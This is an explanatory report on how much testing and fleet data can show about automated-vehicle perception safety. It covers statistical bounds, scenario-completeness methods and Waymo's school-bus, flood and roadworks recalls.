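The best-known early application of this reasoning to automated driving is *Driving to safety*, by RAND researchers Kalra and Paddock (2016). They calculated how far automated cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety with 95% confidence, using US rates for human drivers as the benchmark.

| What the driving has to show | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
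|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than the benchmark, if no such event occurs | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion miles | 125 million | 51 million |
| The rate is lower than the benchmark, if it is truly 20% lower (80% chance of success) | 11 billion miles | 161 million | 65 million |

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to drive the 275 million miles and about 500 years to drive the 11 billion. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone can't demonstrate safety in terms of deaths and injuries before release, and called for other methods to supplement it.

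The US benchmark of one death per 148 million km also shows when a miss-rate limit of 1 in 10,000 would be reasonable. Suppose a scenario occurs once per 100,000 km and every miss kills someone. A 5% miss rate would cause one death per 2 million km, more than 70 times the US rate for all driving. A miss rate of 1 in 10,000 would cause one death per billion km, about 15% of the US rate. Most missed stop signs do not kill anyone, so a weaker limit may be enough for stop signs.

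*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that such mileage models use a normal distribution, which is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes, and proposes a method for zero to ten fatal crashes. This objection has little effect on the RAND figures. The 275 million miles come from the exact formula for zero failures, and the larger distances correspond to almost 100 expected deaths, enough for the normal distribution to be a good approximation.

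Another response is to convert the required distance into a number of simulated scenarios. *Defining Required and Feasible Test Coverage for Scenario-Based Validation* does this and finds that, under its assumptions, the required number is still about ten times what a developer could feasibly simulate.

### Adding prior confidence

Kalra and Paddock's calculation ignores everything known about a car before road testing. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2020) includes this knowledge in a Bayesian calculation. Before testing, the developer states a target failure rate and how confident it is that the car meets the target. This confidence might come from verifying a simple emergency system that doesn't rely on machine learning.

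Many probability distributions are compatible with such a statement. To avoid optimism, the method uses the one that leaves the least confidence after the test. If there are no failures, this distribution allows only two failure rates, the goal and a rate just above the limit the developer wants to prove. Driving n miles without a failure multiplies the odds in favour of the goal by about e^((p − ε)n), where p is the limit and ε is the goal.

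In the paper's example, the goal is to be 100 times safer than human drivers, and the limit is the human fatality rate. A developer who is 90% confident of meeting the goal starts with odds of 9 to 1. Reaching 95% confidence requires odds of 19 to 1, an increase by a factor of 2.1, which takes 69 million miles of driving without a death. A developer who starts with 10% confidence needs a factor of 171 and 476 million miles. The method requires the same distance as Kalra and Paddock's when the initial confidence is about 50%, and no driving when it is 95%.

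For the half-hidden sign, the method can be used to estimate how much testing a good data argument might save. Suppose the development evidence makes a team 90% confident that the detector misses at most 1 sign in 1,000, and the team wants 95% confidence that it misses at most 5%. The team then needs 15 encounters without a miss instead of 59. If the team's initial confidence is only 10%, it needs 103.

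The 90% is hard to justify. An assessor can judge whether the data requirements include snow and whether the images meet them, but there is no established way to convert that judgement into a probability. The prior confidence must also rest on evidence other than the 15 encounters, or the team counts them twice. Zhao and colleagues write that finding evidence for strong enough prior beliefs is an unsolved problem when the required failure rates are very low. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a system-safety mailing list by someone who co-wrote a similar reply to Kalra, states that strong claims remain hard to prove.

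A failure can also make the conservative method much more demanding. After one death, a developer who started with 90% confidence would need 3.88 billion miles to show a rate of at most 4.12 deaths per billion miles. A standard Bayesian calculation that treats all failure rates as equally likely beforehand requires 1.15 billion miles.

### Targeted sampling and reweighting

A team can reduce the driving needed by seeking out half-hidden signs, measuring the detector's miss rate on them, and multiplying it by the scenario's exposure, which is how often the scenario occurs. Estimating the exposure to within 20% takes about 96 occurrences by Kalra and Paddock's formula, or 9.6 million km of ordinary driving logs for a scenario met once per 100,000 km. The logs only have to record these occurrences, so they can come from cars that don't run the detector.

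*Importance sampling* extends this idea to scenarios described by continuous quantities, such as speed and distance. DNV's *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI* describes a method from an assurance company for testing in simulation:

1. Fit a statistical model to early test results to predict where the boundary between safe and unsafe behaviour lies.
2. Draw most further tests from the region where failures seem likely and the rest from normal operation.
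3. Weight each result by how likely the scenario is in normal operation compared with the test sample.
4. Calculate an estimate and an upper limit for the failure probability in normal operation.

The tests drawn from normal operation protect the estimate if the model is wrong about where failures occur. If they make up 10% of the sample, every scenario is at least a tenth as likely in the sample as in operation, so no result can have a weight above 10. But they can't fully replace ordinary testing. If the model overlooks a dangerous region, only 1,000 of 10,000 tests could reveal it. If those 1,000 tests produce no failure there, they limit the probability of meeting the region and failing to about 0.3%, whereas 10,000 ordinary tests without such a failure would limit it to about 0.03%.

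DNV reports tighter limits than with random testing in two case studies, one of a car braking behind another and one of a drone that must stay within a height range. The limits hold only if the simulator is realistic enough and the assumed distribution of operating conditions is right. Both are hard to establish for camera images of rare scenarios.

Dong, Zhao and colleagues apply reweighting to a learned classifier's inputs. They divide the possible inputs into cells so small that all the inputs in a cell should have the same correct label. They use collected data to estimate how often inputs from each cell will occur in operation, and test random inputs from the cell to estimate the classifier's failure rate there. The exposure-weighted sum F gives the overall failure rate.

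The method depends on several assumptions, and two of them are particularly doubtful for rare scenarios. The first is that the collected data represent the conditions of operation, which Dong and colleagues acknowledge is often untrue of training data. The second is that the classifier's most common answer in a cell with no data is the correct label. If the classifier always misreads signs with snow on them, and the data contain no such signs, the method would record the classifier's wrong answers as correct.

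The paper's first example classifies points on a square divided into 62,500 cells. The method estimates a failure rate of 0.49%, although the classifier got 1.8% of the test points wrong. The treatment of empty cells may partly explain the difference. The reported upper limit is also 0.49%, but putting the printed variance into the paper's formula gives 0.88%.

For images, there are far too many possible cells to test, so the method samples small regions around the collected examples. This can show that the classifier is unreliable near a known image, but the estimate leaves out any type of situation that nobody has recorded.

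### Estimating the share of unrecorded types

Even without knowing what the unrecorded types are, a team can estimate how often the car will meet one. The Good-Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, uses the number of types that the data contain exactly once:

unseen mass ≈ types seen exactly once ÷ number of observations

The share of observations that are the only one of their type estimates the chance that a new observation will be of a new type. This works because an observation removed at random is of a type missing from the rest only if it was the only one of its type. If a team has recorded 10,000 encounters and 50 types appear only once, the estimate is 50 ÷ 10,000 = 0.5%, so about one in 200 future encounters would be of a type not in the data. With a sample of this size, chance could easily move the estimate by 0.1 or 0.2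 percentage points.

The estimate depends heavily on how the team defines a type. If every encounter counts as "driving", no type is new and the estimate is zero. If a type includes the exact position of every object, all 10,000 encounters are unique and the estimate is 100%. A useful definition would group situations that the detector handles in the same way, but the team can't be sure which situations those are.

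The estimate also requires future encounters to come from the same distribution as the recorded ones. Data from a dry summer are of little use for estimating the unseen mass in winter. Clustered clips cause a similar error. If a car records a carnival parade in 40 consecutive clips, the parade counts as a common type, although the car encountered it only once. Counting the parade as one encounter would add it to the types seen once and raise the estimate.

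Finally, the unseen mass measures how often new types occur, not how dangerous they are. The 0.5% might consist of oddly decorated lorries that the detector recognises easily, or it might include a few people lying in the road. Without further evidence, the cautious assumption is that the detector fails on all of it, which would mean a failure rate of 0.5%, far too high for most safety requirements.

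### When to stop collecting scenarios

*Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?* (Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2019) proposes a stopping rule based on the *coupon collector's problem*, which is to work out how many random purchases it takes to complete a set of collectable pictures. In the stopping rule, each picture stands for a type of driving scenario, such as a lane change or emergency braking.

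The team counts how often each known type occurs. It then adds an imaginary undiscovered type with a chosen probability and simulates random draws until every type, including the imaginary one, has appeared. If 95% of the simulations finish within S draws, and the team has collected more than S scenarios without finding another type, it can stop collecting.

Hauer and colleagues tried the rule on four distributions of types, three invented and one based on US driving data. Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues applied the rule to highD, a public set of drone recordings of German motorways, in *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions* (2025). They used a neural network to sort three-second scenes into 64, 128 or 253 types. The table gives the number of scenarios required for 95% confidence, by the probability of the undiscovered type.

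| Study and number of known types | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hauer, motorway, 15 (invented) | 2,991 | 29,966 | 332,544 |
| Hauer, motorway, 45 (invented) | 3,001 | 30,312 | 333,595 |
| Hauer, city, 6 (US data) | 3,063 | 29,988 | 299,330 |
| Hauer, city, 30 (invented) | 46,007 | 47,876 | 299,600 |
| Roßberg, motorway, 64 | 3,853 | 29,544 | 296,881 |
| Roßberg, motorway, 128 | 29,986 | 35,549 | 301,999 |
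| Roßberg, motorway, 253 | 35,773 | 39,144 | 296,292 |

Most of these numbers are close to the zero-failure bound, 3 divided by the probability of the undiscovered type. The two figures above 330,000 are about 11% higher than this formula gives, and random variation in the simulations is too small to explain the difference. The main exceptions occur when some known types are rarer than the undiscovered one, because most of the simulated time then passes before the known types reappear.

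This also explains why the studies seem to disagree. Hauer and colleagues found that the number of known types hardly matters, while Roßberg and colleagues found that more types require more data. Dividing the same data into more types makes some of them very rare, and the invented city distribution with 30 types shows the same effect. When the undiscovered type is rare enough, the differences disappear.

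The highD result can't support a claim about completeness on German motorways. The training set has 9,841 scenes, which is enough only for 64 types and an undiscovered type with a probability of 1 in 1,000. The researchers also balanced the data between lane changes and staying in lane, so the frequencies are not those of real traffic. The network assigns every scene to the nearest existing type, however poor the match, so it can't detect a new one. The six types from US data can't support a completeness claim either, because people defined them first and then fitted the recordings to them.

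A team can get a stronger result by fixing its list of scenario types and then collecting new scenarios, with "none of these" as a permitted label. If 30,000 independent scenarios all fit the list, the combined probability of all unlisted types is at most 1 in 10,000 with 95% confidence. The coupon-collector rule, by contrast, limits only the probability of a single type. Both results apply only where the team collected its data. Hauer and colleagues warn that collecting more data in flat country is unlikely to reveal scenarios common in the mountains.

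Another definition of completeness comes from de Gelder and colleagues, who, according to Roßberg and colleagues, describe scenarios with tags and estimate a probability distribution to assess how well the data cover an ODD. A rule to stop collecting data when more data hardly change the distribution could end collection too early, because the estimates for common values would settle long before those for rare ones. The method also can't detect scenarios outside the chosen tags.

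In *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database for the Scenario-Based Assessment* (2024), which also uses highD, de Gelder and colleagues ask whether the driving data contain all the relevant details of the ODD and, separately, whether the scenarios extracted from the data describe all the relevant details in them. These questions can be confused when coverage is reported as a single figure. For example, if a team recorded a cyclist carrying a ladder but extracted only "cyclist ahead", the ladder would be missing from its list of scenarios even though it was in the data.

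Roßberg and colleagues also cite work by Glasmacher and colleagues on how to argue that a scenario concept is complete, and group it with methods that classify scenarios by logical rules. Such rules can be written to cover every case. For example, a vehicle ahead is either braking or not. This approach needs no statistical sample, but it guarantees completeness only for the features in the rules.

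None of these methods has become standard practice. *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of testing at several companies, reports that practitioners kept adding to their scenario collections but described no established way to decide when coverage is sufficient.

### A heavy tail of rare types

Philip Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, has argued that many individually rare types of scenario can together make up most of the risk, a pattern called a *heavy tail*. Developers might then fix every problem they encounter and still make little progress, because the next problem will almost always be a new one.

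In two imaginary cities, a car meets one dangerous surprise per million km. The first city has ten types of surprise, each met once per 10 million km, while the second has 10,000 types, each met once per 10 billion km. After driving 30 million km in either city, a team expects to have met about 30 surprises.

| | Ten types | 10,000 types |
|---|---|---|
| Expected encounters with each type | 3 | 0.003 |
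| Share of the risk that comes from types already met | 95% | 0.3% |
| Distance between surprises after fixing those types | 20 million km | 1 million km |

Fixing each type after meeting it makes the car about 20 times safer in this respect in the first city, but makes almost no difference in the second. The team can tell which city it is in from how often types repeat, though not from the total number of surprises. With ten types, only one or two would have appeared exactly once. With 10,000, nearly all 30 surprises would be of different types. The team can therefore apply the Good-Turing estimate to dangerous surprises alone, which partly makes up for the ordinary estimate's failure to account for severity.

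A heavy tail is less likely for a particular detector if dangerous surprises increasingly repeat known types, or if fixes work beyond the cases that prompted them. If training on images of kangaroos also helps the detector find deer and loose horses, the three behave more like one type than three. To test this, the team could leave some known types out of training, fix others and measure whether detection of the omitted types improves. Even a long tail of types might contribute little risk if the car could respond safely without identifying an object, for example by slowing down for anything solid in its lane.

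Koopman's argument shows that a heavy tail is possible but doesn't establish that real roads have one. Still, a team that claims to have fixed most of the risk should have to prove it, since a short list of fixed problems looks the same in both cities. The team has to show that it is encountering new types of dangerous scenario less often per kilometre, in conditions that have not become easier.

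### Which claims need another argument

Sampling can support a claim that a detector misses no more than a few percent of signs in a named rare condition, if the team can find or stage several dozen independent encounters. It can also support upper limits on how often a scenario occurs and, for a fixed list of scenario types in a stable operating area, on the total probability of the types not yet seen. A good simulator can make these limits much lower, but the claim then also depends on how realistic the simulator is.

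No practical amount of sampling on real roads can show that a detector almost never fails in a scenario that is both rare and deadly, and no finite sample can show that every type of scenario has been listed. Because sampling can't support these claims, the team has to change the system or how it is used. For instance, it could exclude freezing fog from the operational design domain (ODD), but it would then need evidence that the car recognises freezing fog in time to stop safely.

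A developer could also add a second source of information. Suppose the camera misses 1% of half-hidden stop signs and the car's map lacks 1% of them. If these failures are independent, both occur together in 1 of 10,000 encounters, and showing that each source fails at most 1% of the time takes only 299 encounters without a failure. But a sample that small can't establish that the failures are independent. If a common cause made both sources fail in 1 of 1,000 encounters, ten times the calculated rate, 299 encounters would have only a 26% chance of including such a case.

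The team therefore has to base its argument for independence on how the failures arise. For example, a branch that grows across a sign doesn't remove the sign from the map. But a temporary stop sign at roadworks may be both missing from the map and half hidden behind a digger, so the team would need a separate argument for temporary signs.

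## Evidence from vehicles on the road

Cars in service meet each scenario as often as it occurs in real traffic. They also meet conditions that nobody listed and conditions that have changed since the team collected its data, such as a junction that roadworks have rearranged.

A large fleet can quickly collect enough encounters with some rare scenarios. According to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025), Waymo's driverless cars had passed 100 million miles by July 2025 and were adding 2 million miles (3.2 million km) a week. At that rate, the fleet would meet a scenario that occurs once per 100,000 km about 32 times a week. It would have the 59 encounters needed to show a miss rate of at most 5% in two weeks, and the 299 needed for a limit of 1% in ten weeks. But if a scenario occurs only once per 10 billion km, the same fleet would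 take about 60 years on average to meet it. *Dash2Sim* (2026), a paper on turning dashcam videos into driving simulations, explains that each extra hour of driving consists mostly of common scenes, so rare events become more and more expensive to collect.

An encounter is useful to the data argument only if somebody finds out how the detector performed.

### From a flagged event back to the data

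In a 2025 paper on data sets, Abbaspour and colleagues call the usual process a *data flywheel*. Developers find a wrong prediction or label in recordings from cars in service, send the images back to the labellers, retrain the model on the updated data and release it again. They report that Tesla had collected data from more than 9 billion miles of supervised driving this way by early 2026. Waymo uses a second model, called a Critic, to flag poor driving automatically, then trains on the flagged cases in a simulator.

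Suppose a car drives past a stop sign covered in wet snow and its detector misses the sign. The map shows a stop sign there, so the software flags the disagreement between the map and the detector.

1. An engineer checks the recording, and a labeller marks the sign and the snow on it.
2. The team works out whether the data requirements omitted snow on signs (G3.2) or the data fell short of them (G3.3). If the data contained plenty of snowy signs, the fault may lie in the model or elsewhere in the car.
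3. The team writes or tightens the requirement and searches its old recordings for similar signs that nobody flagged.
4. It divides the new encounters between development and verification data. The flagged sign has to go into the development data, because the developers have already studied it.
5. After retraining, independent testers check the model on other snowy signs and repeat the earlier tests.
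6. The team releases the new version gradually and counts how many snowy signs it still misses.

A failure is flagged only if something contradicts the detector. If the detector misses a sign that the map also lacks, and no passenger complains, nobody learns of the failure. A fall in flagged events can therefore mean that the detector has improved or that the flagging method doesn't catch its remaining failures.

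To update the sufficiency claim, an assessor needs a record that contains:

- the recording, with the software version, place and conditions
- the cause of the failure and the evidence for it, including whether perception, prediction or planning was at fault
- the number of times the fleet met the condition, and the number of failures among them
- the new data requirement, and the data set that each new recording went into
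- the results of the old and new versions on the same verification data
- the failures and encounters since the release

The number of encounters is the hardest item to supply. Nothing flags a successful encounter, so the team has to search its recordings for the condition itself.

### School buses in Austin

In Texas, drivers must stop for a school bus displaying its stop signals, and stay stopped. Waymo's cars repeatedly drove past such buses in Austin during the 2025–26 school year. The school district, which has cameras on all 519 of its buses, had counted 24 violations by mid-January, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*.

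| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 August 2025 | Waymo releases new driverless software, which goes into wide use in mid-September |
| 22 September | A car slows for a bus and then passes it, and Waymo finds the event through field monitoring |
| 17 October | The US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, opens an investigation |
| 30 October | Waymo decides to issue a fix outside its normal release schedule |
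| 5–17 November | The fix reaches all affected cars |
| 10 December | Waymo files a recall |
| 11, 13 and 19 December, 12 January 2026 | Cars commit further violations in Austin |
| 6 November 2026 | NHTSA opens an inquiry into whether the fix was adequate |

Manufacturers write their own recall reports, and in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo attributes the fault to prediction and planning. The August software changed how the car predicts other road users' intentions. It could now infer that a car stopped for a bus was blocking the bus, and an existing feature for keeping clear of buses and other priority vehicles then made the car drive on. Waymo adds that the sensors remained fully functional. On this account, the cars recognised the buses well enough to stop for them, so more images of school buses would not have prevented the fault.

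The explanation probably doesn't cover every violation. Waymo links 12 citations to this behaviour, all between 25 September and 14 November, but NPR reports that the Austin district alone had documented 19 violations by early December.

*Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the National Transportation Safety Board, describes one of the later violations. On a clear morning in January, an empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a bus with flashing lights and two extended stop arms. The car sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant replied "No", and the car drove past the bus, as did five other vehicles.

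The assistant's answer was wrong, but it is unclear why the car sent the question. Its perception software may have been unable to detect whether the signals were on, which could indicate a lack of suitable data. Or the software may send this question as a precaution whenever the car stops for a bus. The NTSB had not determined a probable cause when it published its account in March 2026.

One other event hints at a perception problem. In early December, Waymo brought two cars to a four-hour session for which the district provided seven buses from different manufacturers. The district describes this as a test of the software. In FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*, a Waymo spokesperson mentions a joint "data collection of various light patterns and conditions", apparently the same session. Waymo may have suspected that its data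 contained too few light patterns, or it may have been trying to rule this out.

Such a session couldn't have shown that the problem was solved. Even if the cars had passed 100 independent tests, their failure rate could still have been 3%. According to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*, Waymo says its cars handle thousands of school-bus encounters a week. At that volume, even a failure rate of 0.1% would produce a few violations every week. The district recorded three more violations before the end of December.

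NHTSA opened its November 2026 inquiry because most of the incidents it had identified happened after the fix reached all the cars. The period after the fix was much longer than the period before it, so this doesn't prove that the fix was useless. Waymo says it has received no citations since March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Judging the fix requires the rate of violations per encounter before and after it, counting only encounters with buses that had their signals on. Waymo's figure of thousands of encounters a week doesn't separate these from encounters with buses that were just driving along.

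### Flooded roads, closed lanes and a hidden officer

A car can also detect a hazard and respond badly. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car reached a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), it detected "potentially untraversable flood water" and continued at reduced speed. ABC7 News' *Waymo recalls over 3,500 vehicles after robotaxi entered flooded Texas road* (2026) quotes the general finding that, on faster roads, the cars may slow down without stopping when they detect such water.

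Detection therefore worked at least well enough for the car to slow down. Better data might help a car judge the water's depth, but the recall documents do not attribute the event to a lack of data. Waymo first responded by changing where and when its cars drive. NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), the regulator's letter about the recall of 3,791 vehicles, describes tighter weather limits and updated maps as an interim remedy. These changes narrow the ODD, so the data need to cover fewer floods, provided that the new limits keep the cars away from roads that might flood.

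Roadworks are harder to analyse because several unusual things occur together. *Dash2Sim* lists cones and temporary signs, lane closures that contradict the car's map, and workers who direct traffic with hand-held signs. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) records that Waymo filed a recall over freeway construction zones in 2026, after its Field Safety Committee began a series of review meetings in April.

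Two more recalls followed in November, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. One covers cars that may enter a closed freeway lane and keep driving in it. California had just barred Waymo from its freeways because cars had entered active construction zones, and Waymo then stopped using freeways nationwide. The company reports no collisions or injuries from cars driving in closed lanes.

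These accounts do not establish whether the cars failed to detect the cones, gave more weight to the map, or detected the closure and planned a bad path. Only a failure to detect the cones would suggest a gap in the perception data.

The other November recall followed a collision at an intersection where an officer was directing traffic. The car followed the officer's directions, but something temporarily hid the officer from view. The car had evidently recognised the officer, so the fault may lie in how it tracked people it could no longer see or in how it planned its next move. If the fault was in tracking, adding single photographs of police officers would not help, and the data requirement would have to specify video sequences in which an officer gives a signal and then disappears behind a vehicle.

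### Long-tail data sets from fleets

Operators can publish some of the rare events their cars record. Xu and colleagues describe a Waymo data set of 4,021 challenging segments, in which the largest groups are intersections, debris on the road and pedestrians. The selection method kept 0.03% of the driving in its trial. At that rate, a fleet that drives 2 million miles a week would yield about 600 miles of such material weekly, after people had reviewed the 2,000 miles that pass the automatic filters. *UniUGP* (2025), a paper on a driving model that uses the data set, gives the share as less than 0.003%. This appears to be an error, since it is a tenth of the figure Xu and colleagues report.

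These shares depend heavily on the selection rules. *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* describes a data set of 1,000 nine-second scenarios, or two and a half hours of driving. The researchers looked for accidents, road closures, construction zones and bad weather. To find other rare scenarios, they also ranked types of driving by their frequency in nuScenes and excluded the most common types, which together make up 80%. Up to 20% of driving could therefore count as "long-tail", including overtaking and lane changes. That is more than 600 times the share in Waymo's trial, so readers can infer very little from the label alone about how rare a data set's contents are.

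Neither share is an estimate of the unseen mass, because filters find only what their rules describe. Groups such as "pedestrians" are also too broad for a Good-Turing estimate, because none would contain just one example. An operator could help outside assessors more by publishing a detailed list of event types and how many times its fleet had met each one.

### Fleet safety records

Waymo reports that its cars have 91% fewer crashes with serious injuries and 92% fewer crashes with injuries to pedestrians than human drivers in the cities where it operates. NPR reports that analyses by the technology site Ars Technica and the newsletter Understanding AI support the claim that the cars are safer than human drivers. Waymo's 100 million miles are enough to compare injury rates but are less informative about deaths, because Kalra and Paddock calculated that 275 million miles would be needed even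 if the fleet had no deaths. At 2 million miles a week, Waymo would reach 275 million in early 2027, or sooner if the fleet grows.

A low crash rate is strong evidence about the whole vehicle but much weaker evidence about its perception data. Maps, other sensors and cautious planning can prevent a crash after the camera has missed something. Crashes in rare conditions also have little effect on the overall rate. Suppose human drivers would have injured 100 pedestrians over a certain distance, one of them in freezing fog, and a fleet injures eight over the same distance, five of them in freezing fog. The fleet has injured 92% fewer pedestrians overall but five times as many in the fog.

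Some failures don't appear in crash statistics. None of the school-bus violations led to a collision, so Waymo's crash rate would be the same if its cars had stopped for every bus. The district found the violations because its buses carry cameras that record passing cars. Stop signs half hidden by branches don't have cameras, so a detector could miss them for a long time before anyone outside the company noticed.

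The record also applies only to the roads and weather the cars encountered and the software they ran. Good results on city streets do not show that the cars can handle a closed freeway lane, and a new software release can introduce a fault that earlier driving could not have revealed, as one did in August 2025.

### What US rules require after release

A standing NHTSA order requires companies to report certain crashes that involve automated vehicles. One such report led to the investigation in NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026). Blad (2026) recounts in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* that a girl ran into a street in Santa Monica from behind a double-parked SUV, and a Waymo car hit her and caused minor injuries. Waymo says its system detected her as soon as she began to emerge and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph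 before the impact. The company's model predicts that an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph.

If Waymo's account is right, this was a known rare scenario that the perception system handled well. NHTSA is examining how the car behaves near schools at drop-off and pick-up times, including whether it obeys speed limits. One could argue that the car should have been driving more slowly before the girl appeared, because other children and a crossing guard were nearby, but that would be a question about planning rather than perception.

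The school-bus violations involved no crash. NHTSA began looking into them after media reports, according to its *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), although Waymo had found an example through its own monitoring almost four weeks earlier. An operator may know about a dangerous pattern well before the regulator does.

A recall imposes longer-lasting duties. In its letter about flooded roads, NHTSA requires Waymo to describe the final remedy once it exists and to submit eight quarterly reports followed by three annual ones. The recall form has headings for the defect, the safety risk, the cause, the chronology and the remedy, but none for training or test data. In the school-bus report, Waymo left the space for the cause blank and explained the cause under another heading. A company could complete these forms without reconsidering whether its data are sufficient. ISO/PAS 8800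 covers the maintenance of data sets after release, but it is a voluntary specification.

### Who bears the risk of the first encounter

The main argument for learning from operation is that only driving on public roads reveals scenarios that nobody has thought of. Human drivers meet such scenarios too, but what one driver learns does not reach the others, whereas Waymo took less than two weeks to update all 3,067 cars that had the school-bus fault. Keeping an operator's cars off the road would also lead to more deaths if they are safer than human drivers overall.

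The main objection is that other people, who have not agreed to take part in a test, face the danger before the operator has learned anything. The Austin district reported that one car passed a stopped bus while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road. Shared software also makes the problem worse at first, since one fault can affect thousands of cars at once.

Supervised driving lowers this risk because a driver can take over. Tesla's 9 billion miles (about 14.5 billion km) would include, on average, one or two events of a type that occurs once per 10 billion km. But if the driver takes over early, the recording doesn't show what the car would have done, and a driver who has stopped paying attention offers little protection.

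Safety after a first failure depends largely on what the operator does until a fix is verified. After the flood, Waymo restricted its operations the same day. After the school-bus violations, the Austin school district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m., and a district spokesperson told CBS News that the company refused. Waymo said it was confident that its cars were safer around school buses than human drivers, who commit about 7,000 of these violations a year in the district. Human drivers also encounter far more school buses there than Waymo's cars do, so the comparison requires the number of violations per encounter, which the company did not give in its public statements.
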